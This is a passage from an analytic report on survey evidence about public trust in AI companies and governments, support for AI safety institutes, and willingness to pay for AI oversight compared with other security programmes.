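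### Trust in government and trust in companies

Without an experiment comparing companies with governments, the next best evidence is how people's trust in each relates to the policies they want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. It measured support for slowing AI development by averaging answers to three questions, two about government regulation and one about public campaigns, all aimed at slowing it.

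The regression estimates how much support differs between people who are one standard deviation apart in one kind of trust but alike in the other kinds and in traits such as age, sex, income, education and politics. Another version also controls for how risky people think AI is. The table's figures for companies and AI technologies come from the model that measures trust in government with three questions.

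| Trust in | Simple correlation with support for slowing AI | Allowing for other kinds of trust | Also allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (three questions) | −0.05 | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Government (one question) | −0.28 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |

Bullock and colleagues report that people with more trust in government were more in favour of slowing AI, and people with more trust in AI companies were less so. The finding about government holds only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI technologies. In the sample as a whole, those who said they trusted governments more were less likely to want AI slowed (a correlation of −0.28).

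The sign changes because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI technologies (0.62). In the model with the single question, both kinds of trust have negative coefficients, −0.21 for companies and −0.38 for technologies. Adding these two indirect links to the small positive direct one gives 0.09 + 0.68 × (−0.21) + 0.62 × (−0.38), or −0.29, almost exactly the correlation in the table.

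Someone trying to win support for oversight by building trust in a government institute might explain that it tests OpenAI's models with the company's help. That explanation might raise trust in both the institute and OpenAI. If trust in the institute increases support for oversight and trust in the company reduces it, the two effects could cancel out.

The size of the positive link also depends on how trust is measured. Only one of the three questions in the broader measure asked how much people trusted governments. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and someone who thinks regulation can't work has little reason to ask for it. The coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.09 with the trust question alone. Bullock and colleagues ran this check and warn against reading too much into the broader measure.

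These links may not be causal. Respondents answered all the questions in the same survey, so the data don't show which opinion came first. A person who wants AI slowed may lose trust in the companies because they refuse to slow down. Fear of AI may also lower trust in companies and raise support for slowing them, which would link the two even if neither affected the other. Controlling for perceived risk reduces the coefficient for trust in companies from −0.27 to −0.14. We would expect this drop if trust made people feel safer, and so less inclined to want regulation, but we would equally expect it if fear came first. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causal relationships with these data. The survey is also more than three years old and took place under a different president.

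### Whose word people say they would take

By 2026 many Americans were suspicious of the companies' motives. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43 per cent of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 per cent thought the two motives were equal, and 33 per cent did not know enough to judge. The wording may have encouraged the more suspicious answer a little, because that option explained that the rules would favour established firms and block competition. But the option about protecting the public also included an explanation, that the companies were genuinely trying to prevent harm.

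Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53 per cent choosing company benefit, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 65 or over. About half of that gap arises because older people were more likely to say they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures were about 71 and 64 per cent.

The same people preferred the US government to Anthropic as the judge of a model's safety by 30 per cent to 14, with 56 per cent giving no opinion. The question was about one new model that Anthropic and the government were publicly disputing at the time, so it doesn't measure trust in AI oversight generally. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans preferred the government by 38 per cent to 9, so the gap must have been narrower among everyone else. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, without naming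 a company, 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans chose the government. The question seems to become more partisan when it names the two sides of a current dispute.

A week before Verasight's survey, Anthropic proposed a policy framework with compulsory independent safety tests, transparency requirements and government power to block dangerous releases. Despite distrust of the companies, large majorities of respondents backed very similar measures in questions that did not mention any company. It is unknown how many would have answered differently if the questions had credited Anthropic.

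Verasight ran a similar experiment with a politician in place of a company. A random half of respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. The other half read the same proposal from "a Senator". Support was 64 per cent with Sanders's name and 69 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 48 per cent with the name and 59 per cent without it. If about a third of each half were Republicans, the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so the name probably lowered Republican support, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even with the name, nearly half of Republicans backed a drastic proposal from a senator far from their own politics.

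When pollsters ask about trust directly, people say they trust scientists more than companies or politicians. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, commissioned Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. According to the institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69 per cent named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers came first, and companies scored much lower.

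The institute has an interest in that result, but a survey by an AI developer points the same way, and the developer had no obvious reason to publish a figure that put its own industry last. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43 per cent named independent experts, 20 per cent the federal government, 20 per cent international bodies, 19 per cent state and local government, and 15 per cent AI companies.

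In that survey, the federal government leads the companies by only 5 points, whereas independent experts have more than twice the federal government's share. A government testing institute could fit either description. A text could accurately introduce the AI Security Institute as part of a British government department or as a team of more than 100 technical staff who test models, and the second might win more trust. But people may trust experts to make decisions without finding a paragraph more persuasive because experts wrote it, and the energy experiment gives no clear sign that they do. Democrats and Republicans also differed in whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind in the October 2025 survey that tested people's grasp of AI errors, although the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), reporting on that survey, describes AI as an issue without party polarisation.

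### People whom nobody can reach, and people whom companies can

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full results of the Future of Life Institute's survey, shows that one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 35 per cent among people who had never used AI, 29 per cent among conservatives and 30 per cent among people very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Greater concern therefore does not appear to make people more receptive to guidance.

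The survey asked people 16 questions about what AI can already do and grouped them by how many they answered correctly. The 15 per cent with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and non-profits. They were also the most likely to want technology companies to decide how to develop advanced AI. People with the highest scores were more sceptical, and about a quarter of them trusted nobody. This suggests that a developer's explainer would be most persuasive to people who know little about AI, who are the people an explainer is meant for.

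The scores are a slightly awkward measure, however. The questions most people got wrong included whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and both abilities are central to the institute's case for regulation. Someone who has absorbed that case will score higher and be warier of the companies, so part of the link between knowledge and scepticism is built into the test. There were only about 300 low scorers, so each percentage for that group has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

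People who consider themselves experienced with AI resembled the low scorers. Frequent users, self-described experts and people working in technology supported regulation but were more open to involving technology companies. Familiarity with AI products may matter more to these views than knowledge of their risks.

### The experiment still to be done

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to read real material from an AI developer or a regulator and then measures their support for an oversight institution or its budget. Brodeur and colleagues varied the source but did not include companies or governments. Malhotra and colleagues tested companies' voluntary programmes on the environment, not AI, and Verasight varied only the name of a senator. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design.

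A study of this question would need to separate the effect of an organisation's name from the effect of what it chooses to write. To test the name, researchers could draft one paragraph explaining what an institute tests, that companies take part voluntarily, and that the institute cannot stop a release. They would ask a developer, the institute and a group of university scientists to approve the paragraph, so that it could truthfully be credited to any of them. Randomly assigned groups would read it with one of the three names or with no name. Another group would read an unrelated text of the same length. This would avoid the problem in the earlier experiment with benefits and risks articles, where only people assigned to an article could be dropped for reading too fast.

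To test the effect of content, three more groups would read extracts from what the developer, the institute and the scientists have published. If the developer's extract lowered support for compulsory testing but the shared paragraph under the developer's name did not, the company's account of its precautions, rather than its reputation, would be reassuring readers. If the shared paragraph persuaded readers less under the company's name than under the scientists', they would be discounting it because of its source.

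Participants would then say whether they supported the institute's existing testing and whether tests should be compulsory. The researchers would tell every group the institute's current budget, since showing it to only some groups would give those groups extra information, and ask whether to raise it, keep it or cut it. A short quiz would check whether people had understood the text, and another question would check whether they had noticed who wrote it. A second interview a month later would show how much of any effect lasted.

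The main difficulty is sample size. If support stood at 60 per cent with a company's name on the paragraph and 63 per cent with the scientists', detecting the difference would again take about 4,100 people in each group, or roughly 33,000 in eight groups. Asking the main question before the text as well as after it would reduce the number needed, because each person's earlier answer accounts for much of the variation in the later one. The required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two answers. With a correlation of 0.8, about 1,500 people per group would be enough, or 12,000 in total. But some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make every text's effect look smaller than it is. Researchers who wanted to avoid that would need the larger sample, which is still smaller than the one Anthropic paid for in 2025.

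## Which institutions people back and whether they would pay for them

Pollsters have mostly asked whether government should regulate or test AI, without saying which body would do it or what it would cost. When they describe a particular institution, supporters still usually far outnumber opponents, but a fifth or more of people often say they aren't sure. No pollster seems to have asked people whether they would pay for oversight, though large majorities say they would accept slower progress, and opinion is divided on public money for AI research.

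### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey of December 2025 included a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects people's choices. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI or to promote innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each of the 14,239 respondents compared nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

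People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. They favoured government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each. These gaps slightly understate people's preferences, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, they chose the government or international proposal about 53 per cent of the time when the alternative differed on that feature.

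The averages hide large differences between countries:

| Country | Purpose | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, by a modest margin | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
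| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

People had no clear preference between government and firms for writing workplace rules, but they wanted government to write the rules for policing and warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favour government more strongly than people on the right, but they found no such difference.

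The 61 per cent result for safety is lower than in some ordinary polls, where eight in ten or more people choose safety over speed. One reason is that Lundgren and Tallberg kept people who failed their attention check, and careless answers pull every result towards 50 per cent. The choice was also milder, because both proposals in each pair were forms of regulation, and even those with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale on average.

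Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favours innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is the furthest from what citizens want, including Americans. Their results support this on safety, but less strongly on national rules, since Americans had no clear preference about them. The experiment also provides little evidence about support for inspectors, because respondents chose who would develop the regulation and learned nothing about who would test models or punish violations.

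### Who should write the rules, test the models and run them

Americans seem to want different institutions to write the rules for AI and to test it. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 54 per cent thought the US government should create rules for AI companies and 53 per cent thought companies should draw up a shared set. Only 16 per cent would let each company write its own. For safety tests before release, 72 per cent wanted independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent the company itself. People could evidently choose more than one answer, so many may want experts and government to test together.

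Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a national panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They reported the results in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. When asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent of respondents gave a score of 6 or more out of 10, and 48 per cent gave a 10.

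The researchers then asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who picked an actual arrangement chose one of the two partnerships.

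Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some people who chose it may have meant it literally, since one adult in five told Bryson Gillette that they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Explaining the institutions might win support from people who have not thought about the options, but it is less likely to persuade people who have considered them and distrust them all.

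The wording also makes the answers better evidence of who people think should run advanced AI than of who they think should oversee it. A person can trust a company to operate a model and still want government to inspect it, much as airlines fly planes and regulators check them. The wording was meant to be easier for the public than a question about governance, and it is still relevant to oversight because some proposals restrict who may run powerful models.

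Sargent and colleagues used a regression to compare people with different levels of concern about Chinese leadership in AI but similar age, income, sex and views on monitoring and American leadership. People whose concern was five points higher on the ten-point scale had roughly twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". Their odds of choosing a multinational partnership were not significantly lower. People who rated the importance of monitoring five points higher had nearly three times the odds of choosing the multinational partnership.

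Americans' support for international oversight therefore depends on the proposal. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 55 per cent of likely voters wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards and 26 per cent were opposed, after reading that such agreements could constrain America while China carried on. Republicans were in favour by 49 per cent to 33, a much narrower margin than for tests at home. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, 74 per cent backed a treaty against autonomous weapons that included an international agency to enforce it. That proposal specified a danger and gave the agency a definite job, whereas respondents in the conjoint experiment were asked only about the level of the rules.

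In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans wanted the federal government to lead on AI oversight and 15 per cent wanted the states to, while a third were unsure. NatCen reports that 58 per cent of British adults thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely, although those under 45 leaned towards oversight by companies.

### Putting an institute into law

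The AI Policy Institute has asked Americans about the government's testing office under both its original and second names. Its January 2025 survey included three relevant proposals. Each question began with a description, so respondents did not need to have heard of the office. The table compares the answers with those from a similar question in June 2026.

| Proposal | Date | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support, of those who took a side |
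|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the US AI Safety Institute into law | January 2025 | 56% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| Pass a bill that does so and adds other programmes | January 2025 | 47% | 16% | 38% | 75% |
| Create a foundation to support the institute's parent agency, NIST | January 2025 | 43% | 18% | 39% | 70% |
| Write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law | June 2026 | 64% | 17% | 20% | 79% |

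The January description gave only arguments in favour of the institute. It said the institute would help maximise AI's benefits while reducing harm to national security, public safety and individual rights, and that legislation would keep it stable whoever was president. A third of people still had no view, which is a lot after such a favourable introduction.

Support was 9 points lower for the bill, which would also have set up testing facilities, prizes for AI breakthroughs, datasets for researchers and international collaboration. Some people may have supported the institute but not these other measures. The question about the bill also left out most of the praise for the institute, describing it only as a creator of voluntary standards, which could explain part of the difference.

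The foundation question was the only one of the three to mention money. It described NIST as short of federal funds and proposed a foundation that could accept private and philanthropic donations to support the agency's work. The 43 per cent in favour were not agreeing to pay anything themselves. Some of the 18 per cent against may not have wanted companies to help fund an agency that tests their products.

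By June 2026 the share in favour of writing the office into law had risen from 56 to 64 per cent, more than chance would usually produce. Opposition rose too, and only the "not sure" group shrank, so the increase does not show that people had come to like the office more. Among people who took a side, support went from 82 to 79 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Almost everything about the question had also changed. The new version used the office's new name, emphasised cyberattacks and bioweapons, mentioned agreements with major AI companies, and warned that a future administration could abolish the office. It also gave arguments on both sides, with opponents warning of bureaucracy and too much government influence. The 2026 sample included only likely voters. The opposing arguments probably lowered support and the other changes probably raised it, so the 8-point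 rise can't be attributed to any one change or to events between the two polls.

The gap between the parties narrowed as Republican support rose from 48 to 66 per cent and Democratic support from 63 to 67. The January survey took place from 19 to 21 January 2025, as Joe Biden, whose administration created the institute, handed over to Donald Trump. By June 2026 Trump's officials had renamed the institute and adopted it, which may have reassured some Republicans. A description centred on national security may also have appealed to them. Most of the change came from Republicans who had been unsure, whose share fell from 38 to 16 per cent.

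In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 adults in the same month as the first American poll. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 74 per cent supported making the AI Safety Institute a regulator and 82 per cent supported mandatory testing by the institute. Those powers go well beyond the American proposal, which would only have made permanent an office that had no powers. ControlAI advocates the measures it asked about, and its summary gives neither the question wording nor the level of opposition.

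Australians may know little about an AI institute they are willing to judge. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published by Safe AI Campaign, a group that wants enforceable AI rules, reports on a survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026. Only 4 per cent had noticed any recent government announcement about AI. When the next question named the new AI Safety Institute and the National AI Plan, 9 per cent said they had heard of one or the other. So at most 9 per cent had heard of the institute, and some of them may have been guessing.

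After a one-sentence description, 57 per cent expected the institute to be effective, 24 per cent expected it to be ineffective and 18 per cent were unsure. At least 48 per cent of adults expected it to be effective despite having first heard of it only a few minutes earlier. Most of this optimism was mild, since only 12 per cent expected the institute to be "very effective", and the description did not mention any limits on its powers or money.

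### Accepting slower progress

Pollsters usually present slower innovation as the downside of oversight. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88 per cent chose the rules, as did 79 per cent of Republicans. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to strengthen America's technological position and had no obvious reason to want that result.

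In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have wanted both American leadership and the rules. They may have doubted that the rules would make America lose its lead, or thought the rules were worth losing it for. Their answers do not show which. The question was also about *maintaining* rules, which people may find easier to accept than new ones, and did not specify which rules.

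Fewer people accept slower progress when they can avoid the trade-off. The Australian survey offered strict rules "even if it slows innovation", minimal rules, or a balanced approach that protected people and still allowed innovation. Strict rules were chosen by 36 per cent and the balanced approach by 53. The pollster then asked those who chose the balanced approach which way they leaned, which raised the total for strict rules to 69 per cent. Nearly half of the people in that total had first chosen the balanced approach.

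The balanced option had an unfair advantage because it promised both benefits with no downside, which real policies seldom offer. Still, the answers to the two questions together show that about a third of Australians would choose strict rules over a compromise with no apparent downside, and another third would accept strict rules if they had to. Unprompted support for strict rules had also risen from 28 per cent five months earlier.

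Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80 per cent of 933 respondents to another Australian survey would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, argues from these answers that the public would accept regulation that slows AI down.

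A ten-year delay is specific, but respondents would have had to work out its consequences for themselves. If advanced AI would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth, a ten-year delay would leave incomes about a tenth lower than otherwise. People might still accept that, but they would probably answer a question about losing a tenth of their income differently from one about "a ten-year delay".

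Noetel's survey also found that half of the respondents would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. That share is much lower than the 80 per cent who supported the delay. The two questions differ in other ways, including the size of the risk, so the gap may not be due to the benefits alone.

A British example fits the idea that people find it harder to give up benefits they can picture. *UK Compass*, a study of attitudes to AI policy, tested six trade-offs between safety and opportunity. The public was most evenly divided on whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve its services, where the two sides were only 7 points apart. Safety may win easily in polls that set it against "innovation" because hardly anyone knows what innovation they would miss.

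### Public money for AI research

Most of the available evidence on public support for AI funding concerns research, not oversight institutions. In their October 2025 survey, Eom and colleagues also asked Americans whether they supported federal funding for research involving AI. Some 46.5 per cent agreed at least somewhat, 32.2 per cent disagreed and 21.3 per cent did neither. Support for federal funding was about 15 points lower than support for the research itself, which was 61.2 per cent. Support for industry funding was also lower, at 52 per cent, which suggests that some people also had reservations about who would control the research.

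Support seems to be much lower when pollsters name the sum. Fairclough, in *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn't Fund AI Innovation*, describes a June 2024 survey of 1,225 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, and the advocacy group Accountable Tech. Three in five opposed spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayers' money on AI research and development, including 54 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans. Opposition rose by 8 points after respondents read about AI companies' lobbying.

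The sum of $32 billion a year may not explain all of the difference from the 2025 survey. The surveys also used different samples, more than a year apart, and the phrase "taxpayer money" tends to make people think of waste. Still, the sum is about $250 a year for each American household, and people asked about "federal funding" can imagine a much smaller amount.

Neither survey measures support for paying an overseer. People may oppose subsidising AI because they distrust it, and that distrust could make them willing to fund an overseer. In the Data for Progress survey, 73 per cent thought Congress should not fund AI innovation until it had passed laws requiring companies to follow consumer protection guidelines. Many of them saw oversight as a condition of spending on AI rather than a competing use of the money.

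### What oversight costs, and who people think should pay

No pollster seems to have published a question asking whether people would support a specific sum, tax or budget for an AI oversight body. The budgets for these bodies are small. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, compared several governments' spending when it questioned whether Australia's institute had enough money. The table adds the British and American budgets to that comparison and gives each budget per person.

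| Institute | Budget | Cost per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | About 95 pence |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | About A$1.80 |
| Australia | A$29.4 million over four years | About 27 Australian cents |
| Canada | About A$50 million over five years | About 24 Australian cents |
| United States | US$10 million a year | About 3 US cents |

If a poll told Americans that their AI testing office costs each of them 3 cents a year, it might find overwhelming support for tripling the budget. That would reveal little, because few people would refuse a few cents for anything that sounded useful. Even a larger proposal, a $48 million request for NIST that included its new AI Safety Institute, came to about 14 cents per resident. Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes a joint letter from industry and advocacy groups urging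 Congress to meet that request.

The closest survey questions about revenue are about taxes on AI companies. Data for Progress reported in July 2026 that 74 per cent of American voters supported such a tax if it paid for retraining displaced workers, compared with 59 per cent if it paid for a universal basic income. In Britain, YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* found 47 per cent in favour of a tax on AI and 20 per cent against, in an article about taxing work that AI does in place of people.

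A levy on developers to fund their own regulator might therefore be popular. Drug companies already pay fees that cover part of the FDA's budget. The AI Policy Institute found that costs to companies put few voters off. In June 2026, 70 per cent supported compulsory cybersecurity protections for advanced AI and 14 per cent opposed them, after reading that the rules could burden companies with costly compliance. But people who are happy to charge OpenAI might not be willing to pay more tax themselves, or to accept a more expensive subscription if OpenAI passed on the cost.

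### How to measure willingness to pay

Someone who would pay 10 pence a year for an AI regulator and someone who would pay £500 both answer "support" in an ordinary poll. If the regulator would cost each household £20 a year, only the second would still back it. Poll questions that don't mention a price therefore usually overstate how many people would back an institution once they had to pay for it.

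Economists use contingent valuation to measure how much people would pay for a public service. They describe the service and how people would pay for it, then ask each respondent whether they would accept a bill of a particular amount, which varies at random between respondents. The share who say yes normally falls as the amount rises, and researchers use the resulting curve to estimate how much the public values the service.

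*Estimating the economic value of ultrafine particles information* (2021) applied the method in South Korea to a proposed system for monitoring tiny airborne particles. The case is a useful model for AI oversight because the system would measure a danger and tell people about it without directly removing it. The researchers surveyed 455 people to choose realistic amounts, then asked 1,042 adults aged 20 to 69 whether their household would pay a given amount of extra income tax each year for five years to build the system.

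Some people would pay nothing, whatever the service. The researchers allowed for them with a "spike model", so called because it puts a cluster of people at exactly zero. In its standard form, the share of households willing to pay at least a sum *A* is

*S*(*A*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*bA* − *a*))

where *a* reflects how many people would pay anything at all, and *b* how fast support falls as the price rises. The average willingness to pay is the area under that curve, which is ln(1 + e^*a*) ÷ *b*.

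Suppose a British survey found that 60 per cent of households would pay something for the AI Security Institute and 25 per cent would pay £5 a year. Then *a* is about 0.41, *b* is about 0.30, and the average is about £3.05. The institute costs roughly £2.30 per household, so the public would value it at more than its cost. If only 10 per cent would pay £5, the average would be about £1.76, which is less than the institute costs. An ordinary poll might report 60 per cent support in both cases.

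A conjoint experiment can also estimate how much people would pay for a feature of a proposal. If Lundgren and Tallberg had included an annual tax in their proposals, they could have compared its effect with those of the other features. For example, if every extra £10 of tax made people 3 points less likely to choose a proposal, the 12-point advantage of safety over innovation would be worth £40 a year.

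The amounts people say they would pay in a survey can be misleading. People often promise more money in a hypothetical question than they would hand over, and some researchers warn respondents about this before asking. Many people also give much the same answer for a small benefit as for a large one, so careful surveys vary the size of the benefit to see whether the amounts change. Surveys can also understate how much people value a service, because someone who values it may refuse to pay if they object to any new tax or think the companies should pay. Good surveys ask people why they refused, which helps separate those objections from a lack of interest in the service.

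### An economist's benchmark

Economists can also estimate how much spending the danger would justify, without asking the public. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that sum over 20 years gives $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5 per cent of the economy's output.

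Jones, an economist at Stanford University, also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In his fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if people now alive give no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1 per cent is around $300 billion, about 30,000 times the budget of the government's testing office.

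These figures don't show what voters would pay. They depend on the size of the risk, which experts disagree about widely, and on whether spending would reduce it. The $10 million value also comes from much smaller risks. People might well pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, but most could not afford $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, so scaling up the value becomes less reliable as the risk grows. The Covid comparison is also loose, because much of the lost output came from people protecting themselves rather than from a decision to spend.

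Other assumptions give even higher figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a person would give up at least 70 per cent of their consumption every year to swap a future with a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction for a safe and extremely prosperous one. If extinction would come a century from now, the result depends much more on how heavily people discount the future. The figure is also high partly because the safe future is so prosperous, which gives people more to lose.

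Such calculations justify a large budget only if there are useful ways to spend it. Jones says the 5 per cent figure depends on how effective the spending would be. Extra money could help an AI safety institute hire more evaluators and run better tests, but if a developer can still refuse the institute access to a model, the money may do little to reduce the risk from that model.

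## How opinion on AI oversight compares with opinion on other security programmes

YouGov (2026) polled 1,559 American adults on both AI and the defence budget in late July 2026. Thirty per cent favoured raising defence spending from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion, and 55 per cent were opposed. Among Republicans 65 per cent were in favour, compared with 11 per cent of Democrats. The parties were much closer on AI, which 68 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans thought was advancing too quickly. That 12-point gap is typical of polls on regulating AI, where the parties differ by zero to about 20 points.

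The comparison slightly favours AI oversight, because the defence question mentioned a very large sum to be spent under a Republican president, while the AI question mentioned no cost. The proposed increase alone is about 25,000 times the annual budget of the government's AI testing office. No pollster seems to have asked about money for AI oversight and defence side by side, so there is less evidence on spending than on perceived threat, party division and knowledge.

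### Where AI ranks among threats

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked 2,000 Americans about 15 global risks. Each person rated about five of the risks on how likely each was to occur within ten years and how large its impact would be, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). The averages below come from GovAI's *Appendix C*.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
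|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and only a failure to address climate change had a lower impact score. The definitions may have lowered AI's scores. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, the survey described AI's harmful consequences as widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment, so someone who expected AI to destroy millions of jobs but not to harm the environment could reasonably have given it a low score. The ranking was also a poor forecast, since infectious disease came twelfth for likelihood about a year and a half before Covid-19 appeared.

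By 2026 AI had moved up at least one ranking of public fears, Chapman University's annual survey of Americans, which covers fears from corrupt officials to flu. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) reports that 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third, and 49.7 per cent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the economy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) adds that both fears ranked above cyberterrorism and climate change. Fear of AI replacing people at work ranked lower, just behind fear of Iran using nuclear weapons.

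Fear of AI rose less dramatically than the headlines suggest. The margin of error was 3.79 points, so the fears ranked third to tenth are practically tied. Chapman had also just added the questions about AI's effects on politics and the economy, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with. AI moved up the ranking partly because most of the familiar fears declined. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found that 55.9 per cent feared cyberterrorism, and that figure must have fallen by at least six points to rank below AI's effect on the economy a year later. Fear of corrupt officials fell by eight points and fear of a loved one's serious illness by seven.

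Neither of the two AI fears in the top ten concerns the dangers that government testers mainly look for, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. A person afraid that AI will corrupt elections may have little interest in whether a model can find a software flaw. The fear was more common among people who never use AI (55 per cent) than among weekly users (46 per cent), according to a Greek report on the survey, Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

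### How the format changes the gap

Americans' concern about AI causing human extinction looks closer to their concern about nuclear war when YouGov asks about each danger separately than when it asks people to choose from a list. In a 2023 poll that asked about each separately, 66 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 53 per cent about a pandemic and 46 per cent about AI, which YouGov placed fifth of nine. When people could pick up to three likely causes from a list in 2023, 55 per cent picked nuclear war and about 17 per cent picked AI or robots, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). AI's figure was 70 per cent of nuclear war's in the first format and about 31 per cent in the second.

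Answers to the pick-three question have hardly changed since. In August 2025 YouGov again found that 55 per cent chose nuclear war, while 26 per cent chose a pandemic and 16 per cent chose AI. AI systems improved enormously in those two years, so greater capability alone evidently does not push AI up such a list. Mentions of AI did rise after 2024 in answers to the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, though its samples were much smaller. The results may differ because a list brings AI to mind for people who would not have thought of it themselves, so news coverage adds less.

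Polls can produce different scores even when they use the same phrase on the same scale. In February 2023, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans considered cyberterrorism a "critical threat" (UPI, 2023). That September, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation that surveys Americans on foreign policy, found that 72 per cent said this of cyber attacks on American computers. The word "terrorism" and the change of pollster may each have contributed to the gap. Gallup's list of 11 threats did not include AI, so anyone who compares an AI figure from one poll with a cyber figure from another risks mistaking a difference in wording for a difference in opinion.

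### The statement on pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023, AI executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June, and 59 per cent agreed while 26 per cent disagreed. Agreement bias probably inflated the 59 per cent.

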